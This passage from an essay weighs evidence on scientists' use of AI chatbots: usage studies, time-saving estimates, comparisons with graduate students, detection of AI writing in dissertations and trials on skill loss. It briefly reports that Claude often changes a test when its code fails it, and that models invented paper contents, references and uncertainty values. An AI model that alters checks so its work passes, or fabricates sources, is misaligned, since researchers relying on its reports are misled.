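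The companies also measured use differently, OpenAI by message and Anthropic by session. If a researcher sent 2 messages about a paper's method, 10 about code and 3 about a paragraph of text, OpenAI would count 15 messages in three categories, while Anthropic would count one session of data analysis. OpenAI also reports the average scientist, so heavy users have less influence on its figures than on Anthropic's. For example, if one person sends 900 messages about code and nine others each send 100 about reading, code makes up half of all messages but only 10% of the average person's.

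Those heavy users are mostly in a few fields. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of research sessions in Claude Code. Chemists and medical researchers use Claude less, relative to their numbers. Patterns that seem to apply to scientists in general may therefore largely reflect how people who already program use it.

The studies agree that scientists mostly use chatbots for work that already exists as text, code or data. Anthropic had a language model rank research tasks by how well AI can do them. Tasks in the top fifth, such as plotting data, made up about twice as large a share of Claude use as of research time, and about four times as large a share of Claude Code use. Hardly anyone used Claude for the bottom fifth, which is mostly physical work. Scientists seem to have a fair idea of where the tool helps, though the model's ranking may only reflect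 what people tend to use AI for.

For some activities, usage records are more believable than surveys. In Anthropic's survey of social scientists in early 2026, only a third of those who used AI for research said they had used it to draft prose. In the Claude records from August and September, drafting a manuscript was the most common task, at 18.6% of sessions, and it was also the most common task in Claude Code. The two samples cover different people and months, and a few people can produce many sessions, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone hid their use. But the ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann, quoted by 许, sees a huge gap between how widely researchers use AI for writing and how often they acknowledge it. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's sample used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts. Many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review, so scientists would probably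 have reported it less often in a questionnaire.

### Few messages about ideas

The scientists in Anthropic's survey ranked coming up with ideas as the most important activity for their results, followed by data gathering. Both take up a much smaller share of Claude sessions than of research time. The gap for data gathering is easy to explain, because a chatbot can't do physical tasks such as collecting blood samples.

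EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) lists the company's suggestions for why idea generation did not appear more often in the sessions. Some scientists may prefer to think up their own ideas, some may find the models weak at it, and some ideas may come up during sessions that the classifier labelled as something else. Comparing the rankings with the sessions also mixes two groups, because mostly life and health scientists ranked the activities, while computer scientists produced a large part of the sessions.

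Many scientists can use a chatbot for ideas even if only a small share of their messages are about ideas. OpenAI found that 68% of its scientists had sent at least three messages about ideas during the study. If each of them devoted 5% of their messages to ideas, ideas would make up only 3.4% of the average scientist's messages. A good suggestion about what to study may take one short exchange, while the code to test it may take fifty, so we can't tell from either study how much the models influence what scientists choose to work on.

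In roughly seven out of ten messages about ideas in OpenAI's records, the scientist supplied the starting point. The scientist brought a specific question and wanted help with it in about 35% of these messages, and wanted ChatGPT to improve an existing idea in 36%. Scientists asked ChatGPT to propose the research question in only 23%, and the remaining 6% didn't fit any of these categories.

The scientific integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik worries that people who get ideas from AI will crowd into the same popular topics. The 23% are the obvious concern, but a model that "improves" an idea can also push it towards what everyone else is doing. Liao told Nature that the effect on ideas remains an important open question, including how many of the models' suggestions end up in finished papers. Answering that would require matching chat logs with what the same scientists later publish.

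### Evidence of checking

Liao and colleagues report that scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer after 38% of requests about writing and 34% of requests about research software. Within the same kind of task, these follow-ups were more common when the request needed more expertise.

Follow-ups are a poor measure of checking, so this finding doesn't show that a third of the work was checked and two-thirds accepted blindly. A request to shorten an abstract counts as a revision even if the scientist checked none of its claims. And a scientist who runs the code, compares the result with last year's and finds nothing wrong has no reason to write back.

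Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 written accounts from a 2025 survey, each describing one programming task and how the researcher judged the result. Over half mentioned running the code, but few mentioned automated tests or review by another person. Running the code alone would not have caught the fault in charleslow's film search.

Researchers' confidence in their evaluation of the tool's output was unrelated to how they had evaluated it. It was related mainly to how much they trusted the tool and themselves. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than their own judgement, while experienced programmers trusted their own judgement more. People may have left out checks they took for granted, so their accounts probably understate how much checking they do. Such omissions less easily explain why confidence was unrelated to method.

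In OpenAI's survey, 45.4% of respondents named the time needed to check and correct output as a difficulty, making it the most common answer. With 251 answers, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. It is unclear whether the other 55% have work that is easy to check or don't check much.

### Estimates of the hours saved

OpenAI asked respondents how long they would need without AI to do work of the same quality. They estimated about 1.9 times as long for all their research activities together. The estimate was 2.83 times for software, about twice for ideas and 1.35 times for administration, the lowest of the eight activities. By these estimates, AI saves 65% of the time that software work would otherwise take and 26% for administration. The order is plausible because researchers can test a program by running it, while administrative forms usually have to wait for a signature.

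The average saving of nearly 7 hours a week in Google's survey may be compatible with a 1.9-fold speedup. If a scientist works with AI for about 7.8 hours a week, or one working day, on tasks that would otherwise take 1.9 times as long, the saving is about 7 hours. In a 40-hour week, that scientist does work that used to take 47 hours, an increase of about 18%.

Both numbers are estimates rather than measurements. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told Nature that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. The developers in METR's first trial, for example, wrongly thought AI had sped them up. Liao maintains that AI has already helped scientists work faster. That may well be right, particularly for code, but we can't determine from a survey of volunteers whether the factor is 2.8 or 1.5.

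Estimates of time saved can also mislead when respondents are honest and remember accurately. A scientist who now spends 5 hours a week on code with AI might correctly say that the same work would take 14 hours without it. But before AI, that scientist may have spent 5 hours a week on code and run fewer analyses. In that case, AI lets the scientist do more analysis, which is a real benefit, but doesn't free 9 hours for anything else. Google's respondents said they mostly put the time back into research, so some of their 7 hours may reflect extra work rather than free time.

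The most quoted result of OpenAI's survey, that 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, is a forecast, so it is even further from a measurement. Respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and estimated how long it would take with it. Half answered 4 to 7 years, and 22% answered less than 3. In mathematics and statistics, 31% answered less than 3 years, compared with 10% in engineering. Of the reasons respondents gave for their optimism, 52% were about finishing tasks faster and 23% were about finding more promising questions.

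### More hypotheses than anyone can test

If AI speeds up some tasks, work should pile up at the tasks where it helps least. In Google's survey of 637 scientists, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown and 25% said it had shrunk, a difference far too large to be due to chance in who answered. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards physical experiments and validation. This fits the randomised trial in which social scientists with Claude Code started more projects but did not finish more papers.

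A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad, because a laboratory may also be testing more hypotheses than before. Suppose a laboratory thinks of 10 hypotheses a year and tests 8. With AI, it thinks of 20 and tests 12. Its backlog now grows by 8 a year instead of 2, but it tests 50% more hypotheses. Whether it learns more depends on which 12 it picks, and the experiments on judging proposals give little reason to leave that choice to a model.

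It is also unclear how much of the backlog growth AI caused. Most researchers collect ideas faster than they can test them, and the survey had no comparison group without AI. The 25% whose backlog shrank may work in fields where the test is itself a computation, so AI speeds up testing as much as thinking, but the averages don't show whether this is so.

Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists report a shift towards safer questions. If that is right, some of the new hypotheses may be ones that researchers would not have bothered to write down before.

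### Anthropic's scenarios for faster research

Anthropic went beyond its records and calculated how much more research a fixed budget could buy. Its headline figure was a sixteenfold increase. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) rightly describes this as a modelling result, not an observed gain, and Anthropic presents the calculations as scenarios, not forecasts.

The most cautious scenario in 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026) assumes that everyone uses AI at its present level of ability. Each task is rated by the share of human hours that AI can take over (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). Across all tasks, that share is between 27% and 52% of researchers' hours, with a median of 38%. The assumed costs are $95 an hour for a researcher and $30 an hour for an AI agent. The agent is assumed to need 0.2 hours to replace one human hour, so $6 of AI replaces $95 of labour.

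A simple version of the calculation, close to Amdahl's law, gives nearly the same results. If AI takes over a share f of the hours, output per dollar rises by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f × 6/95).

This is 1.34 when f = 0.27 and 1.95 when f = 0.52. Anthropic's own figures range from 1.35 for the arts to 2.02 for statistics, with chemistry at 1.41 and computer science at 1.96.

In a bolder scenario, AI does 75% of all non-physical work, and output in computer science rises almost eightfold. The 75% is presumably an average over all fields, because automating 75% of the work in one field would raise its output only 3.4-fold. In the boldest scenario, AI does all non-physical work, and output in fields such as statistics and economics rises 15- to 16-fold. That ceiling is the ratio of the assumed prices, 95/6 = 15.8, so it would rise to about 32 if AI cost half as much.

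Anthropic estimates that biology, chemistry and materials science would gain only three- to fourfold even then, because about 40% of the work is physical. The simple formula gives them a gain of 2.3. Anthropic's higher figure probably assumes that laboratories would shift towards the work that AI has made faster, for example by running more simulations and fewer experiments. Scientists would have to judge how far laboratories could do this without weakening the evidence, because neither calculation measures that.

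The scenarios don't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or whether the hypotheses are any good. The most extreme one also assumes that researchers spend no time checking the non-physical work, which is hard to reconcile with what scientists told OpenAI and Google. If a researcher spent just 15 minutes checking the AI's output for each hour of work it replaces, that would add $23.75 to the $6 and lower the ceiling from 15.8 to 3.2.

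## Chatbots compared with graduate students

Researchers who describe working with a coding agent often compare it to a graduate student. In *Claude Code for the Working Mathematician*, the mathematician Robert Lipshitz (2026) compares Claude to a good-natured student who is neither very hardworking nor very talented, but is always available. He adds that this isn't quite fair, because Claude is better than almost anyone at fixing typesetting problems and more accurate than he is at applying a sign convention consistently throughout a paper.

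### What a supervisor gets from each

The table compares the two as assistants. Much of what people say about the student's side is impression.

| | Model | Graduate student | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnaround | Minutes to hours | Days to months | Timings for models, estimates for students |
| Cost | From $20 a month | A stipend for years | Known prices |
| Memory across months | Whatever is in its files | Good, until the student leaves | Documented failures for models, impression for students |
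| Saying "I don't know" | Often invents an answer | Varies | Documented failures for models, impression for students |
| Responsibility for errors | None | Shared with the supervisor | Convention |
| Growth in judgement | Mostly through new releases | Through practice and correction | Mostly impression |

Chatbots are clearly faster than graduate students. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) reports that Gemini wrote, debugged and launched some experiments for him in 15 minutes for under a dollar. He estimates that he or a student would have needed a day or two. The experiments were still running when he wrote this, so the 15 minutes don't include finding out whether they worked.

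A large project costs more than the basic $20 subscription. *The Vibe Physics Human Moat* points out that Schwartz's physics paper took about 27.5 million tokens of input and 8.6 million of output, far more than that plan covers. At assumed prices of $5 and $25 per million tokens, the total would be about $350, which is still very little compared with a student's stipend. But Schwartz's hours suggest that supervising a model may take as much time as supervising a student.

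Claude relies on text files that it saves to remember things between conversations, and Lipshitz finds that he has to remind it to write them. A student may remember in October why the group dropped a sample in March, even if nobody wrote it down. But the group loses that knowledge when the student graduates, whereas it keeps Claude's files.

Lipshitz also warns that Claude sometimes invents the contents of a paper it can't open, and often changes a test when its code fails it. Students bluff too, and none of these researchers measured how often. Schwartz says he would have had to check everything in a student's first project as well, but no student would have handed him a complete draft after three days and called it perfect. Newer models may be better at holding to a correct answer. In recent months, when Lipshitz argued with Claude about a plus or minus sign, he nearly always concluded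 that Claude was right.

A student who makes a serious mistake has to explain it at the next meeting and may have their name on the paper. However capable a chatbot is, it has no reputation to lose, so the researcher who used it has to answer for its mistakes.

Lipshitz puts the mathematical intuition of the strongest models at the level of "an okay graduate student". This is one person's impression from July 2026, and he says the models had improved noticeably in six months. Schwartz showed young physicists in Denver a slide, photographed by Chua, that read, "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not." An individual student does get better, partly because of the supervisor's corrections, even if Schwartz is right about physicists as a group. Correcting a model improves the current project and perhaps the model's notes, but the next big improvement usually comes from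 the company that makes the model.

### An astronomy class with seven students

A doctoral project is also supposed to train the student. *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (Zabludoff, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a course on galaxies at the University of Arizona in autumn 2025, in which seven first-year PhD students used language models for original research. Each had to find an unanswered question, use a model to help obtain and analyse the data, check the results and write a paper in their own words. The aim was a paper good enough to submit to a journal. Five of the seven were specialising in areas of astronomy other than galaxies.

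Every student finished a draft with new analysis or simulations, but no draft was ready to submit. Most students spent 5 to 10 hours with the models, and about half said the models had saved them time. The student who used the models most, for about 30 hours, said using them had wasted time overall.

The models helped most at the start. One student thought that reading enough to choose a topic would have taken days or weeks without them. The models were also good at plots and simple bugs. In one case, ChatGPT detected physically impossible changes in a plot of the energy and angular momentum of three orbiting stars, and identified the wrong equation in the code.

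By what appears to be one student's rough estimate, the models gave a wrong link, credited a paper to the wrong people or summarised it incorrectly about 20% of the time. For example, Claude described a 2025 telescope study of young stars in a nearby galaxy, but both links it gave led to a review of the chemistry of galaxies' outer regions. If that estimate is right, a list of 40 references would contain about 8 bad ones, and the student would have to open all 40 to find them.

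Complex code was harder to check. The student with the three stars also tried to simulate a clump of dark matter flying past them, but the results made no physical sense, and neither ChatGPT nor Gemini could explain why. The student eventually found that the code combined parameters from two papers' descriptions of the Milky Way's gravity, and the student had known about only one of the papers. Another student received code for downloading data from archives that don't exist. When the student asked for measurement uncertainties, the model often made them up by taking 10% of each value.

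The class had no comparison group, and first-year students might not write a publishable paper in one semester without a model either. The students also co-wrote the report, and no outside expert graded their drafts. Many of the technical faults should be less common with current agents, which can search the web and run their own code.

The student who found the gravity error concluded more generally that you have to understand what the model is doing before you build on it. Students also worried that the model would do their thinking for them. One disliked that ChatGPT kept suggesting the next step, because a less experienced researcher might accept each suggestion without considering it. In future years, students will decide for themselves whether to use a model.

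### AI writing in dissertations

Most PhD students don't report on their use of AI this openly. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) examined the dissertations of about 226,000 people who earned US doctorates in STEM fields between 2019 and May 2026. They found AI writing in none of the dissertations filed before 2023 and in 29% of those filed in 2026. 李惠钰 (2026) reports in *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* that the share was 1.7% in 2023 and 18.8% in 2025, and that mathematics and computer science had the highest rate, 36%.

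Gross and colleagues used Pangram, a commercial detector. It is a model trained on texts by people and by language models to recognize the patterns of wording typical of each. The team ran it on every abstract and on a sample of complete dissertations, and confirmed that an AI-written abstract is a good sign of AI writing in the rest of the dissertation.

Students who graduated before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 almost certainly wrote their own dissertations, so any AI writing that a detector finds in them is probably a false alarm. Pangram found essentially none. *Increase in AI-generated text in higher education dissertations from 2020 to 2025*, a smaller study of 40 dissertations, put the AI-generated share of the text at 2.3% in 2020, which suggests that its detector sometimes mistakes human writing for AI writing.

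This check can't determine how to classify a student's own text after a model has edited it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) discusses classifying light editing as either AI writing or human writing with assistance. Pangram classified 90% of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-generated, so light polishing probably doesn't explain most of them. But a student could have written a full draft, perhaps in another language, and asked the model to rewrite it. AI writing was more common among students from non-English-speaking countries, which would fit this explanation.

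The same team found AI writing in 11.1% of the 2026 philosophy dissertations analysed so far. Weinberg (2026), in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations*, cautions that such figures don't show how the students used AI. The figures also leave out students who used a model only for code or ideas.

Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclose any use of AI. Even if every disclosure came from a student whose dissertation contained AI writing, more than 80% of such students disclosed nothing. They may not have broken a rule, since few universities have a policy that explicitly covers dissertation research. Gross and colleagues disclose that they used Claude to draft parts of their own paper and then revised the drafts substantially, and they take responsibility for all errors.

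The team also used LinkedIn profiles to see where graduates went to work. Graduates whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely to enter academic research, and more likely to enter industry, than others in the same programme and year. For graduates whose first degree was from the United States, 李惠钰 gives the differences as 17% and 16% respectively.

Relying on AI may not have made these students worse researchers. Gross suggests that students who already plan to leave academia may use AI more because they don't expect anyone to judge them by their dissertation.

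A small difference of this kind would be enough. Suppose 100 students in a programme want academic jobs, 100 want jobs in industry, and all of them get what they want. If 26 of the first group and 34 of the second use AI to write their dissertations, then 26 of the 60 users (43%) enter academia, compared with 74 of the 140 non-users (53%). The users are 18% less likely to become academics, even though AI had no effect on anyone's career.

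Comparing students within a programme and year removes differences between universities, but not differences in what the students want, how well they write or how much time they have. Even if AI writing did push people towards industry, that wouldn't show they were less capable, because pay and the shortage of academic jobs matter too.

### What people learned while using AI

A randomised experiment avoids the problem that people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could ask a chatbot that was able to write the full, correct code. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

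People with the chatbot scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives it as 17. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the chatbot ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

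People used the chatbot in very different ways, which the average doesn't show. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the users into six groups.

| How they used the chatbot | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
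| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. It looks as though people can use a chatbot and still learn if they ask it to explain things. But Shen and Tamkin did not randomly assign these habits, and people who ask for explanations may be more interested or learn faster anyway. The highest score also comes from only two people.

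The programmers were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to learn. They took the quiz straight afterwards, so it doesn't show what they would have remembered a month later. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an old model, but a better one wouldn't obviously help, because GPT-4o could already solve both tasks.

A second experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), had 54 computer science students build a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent built a more accurate game in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code. When they then had to add features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the other students, and worse after adjustment for the better code they had started from.

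Beginners using the agent wrote code as accurate as that of more skilled students, but they understood it less. A supervisor who looks only at the code can therefore no longer tell which students understand it.

### Whether students need the routine work

Minas Karamanis imagines two first-year astrophysics students, Alice and Bob, in an essay that *The machines are not, in fact, fine* (Boxo Barks, 2026) quotes at length and criticises. Each student gets a project that their supervisor could do in a month or two. Alice reads the papers, gets stuck and fixes her own code. Bob has an agent do all of this. After a year, each has published a respectable paper, but only Alice could do the next project alone. On this view, the main purpose of the paper was to train a scientist.

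The essay draws on the astrophysicist David Hogg, who argues that a supervisor should take on a student for the student's benefit, not because the result is needed. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* raises the concern that replacing students would also threaten the apprenticeship that produces a field's next researchers. In *I am no longer chairing defenses or joining committees* (2025), a professor refuses to supervise theses written with generative AI because time meant for training people would go to reading and editing a model's text.

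Boxo Barks disputes the essay's claim that what matters about Alice can't be counted, arguing that a student's understanding of science can be measured, though imperfectly. The two programming experiments measured something similar, and their results mostly support Karamanis. People who used AI finished the task but understood less of it. The debugging result is especially relevant because much of Schwartz's work supervising Claude was finding out why something was wrong. But a student who used the agent to ask questions might end up much closer to Alice than to Bob.

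Raffel is more hopeful about giving up routine work. He recalls a successful young researcher who had decided to get very good at running experiments quickly, a skill that anyone who can prompt a model now has. He also thinks many mediocre papers exist because someone had spent a year on a project and had to publish something. If an agent can test the idea in a week, a researcher can drop a disappointing result and try something more ambitious. Students could then reach a hard problem in their first year instead of their third.

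The astronomy class partly supports this view. Its students got original results on open questions within a semester, mostly outside their own specialities, and one said the models' help with code left more time to think about the science. However, none of the papers was finished, and the hardest simulation depended on a student who could work out what was wrong with it.

It is also uncertain whether people use the freed time for harder work. In a survey of software developers, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), respondents said that with AI they spent less time stepping through code, reading documentation and talking problems through with colleagues. They also reported losing track more often of what their code was supposed to do, but solving hard problems independently about as often as before. These are developers' own impressions, and a doctoral student with a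 good supervisor might use the time differently.

Much of the disagreement may depend on whether the student can already do the task. Lipshitz loses little when Claude keeps track of a sign for him, because he has done it for years and can argue about the answer. A student who has never done it can't judge the result. It would make sense for students to do each kind of routine work by hand until they can reliably spot mistakes in it, and then delegate it. No study here tests how much practice that takes.

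The evidence is better on whether the person or the AI should make the first attempt. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about a thousand high-school students, in which a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. In another trial, with 968 people, participants practised empathic communication themselves, got feedback from the AI, and improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect.

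The design of the assistant matters too. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), people using an assistant built for teaching learned more than those using an ordinary one, by 0.56 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.10 to 1.05). Working with another person may also help. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), a study with 20 participants, people relied less on AI-generated code when they also had a human partner.

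These studies cover other subjects and much shorter periods than a doctorate, but a supervisor can easily try the same approach. The student could write the first draft of an analysis and then ask the model to criticise it. At the next meeting, the supervisor could pick a few lines of the code and ask what would happen if they changed, one of the ways Balepur and colleagues tested understanding.
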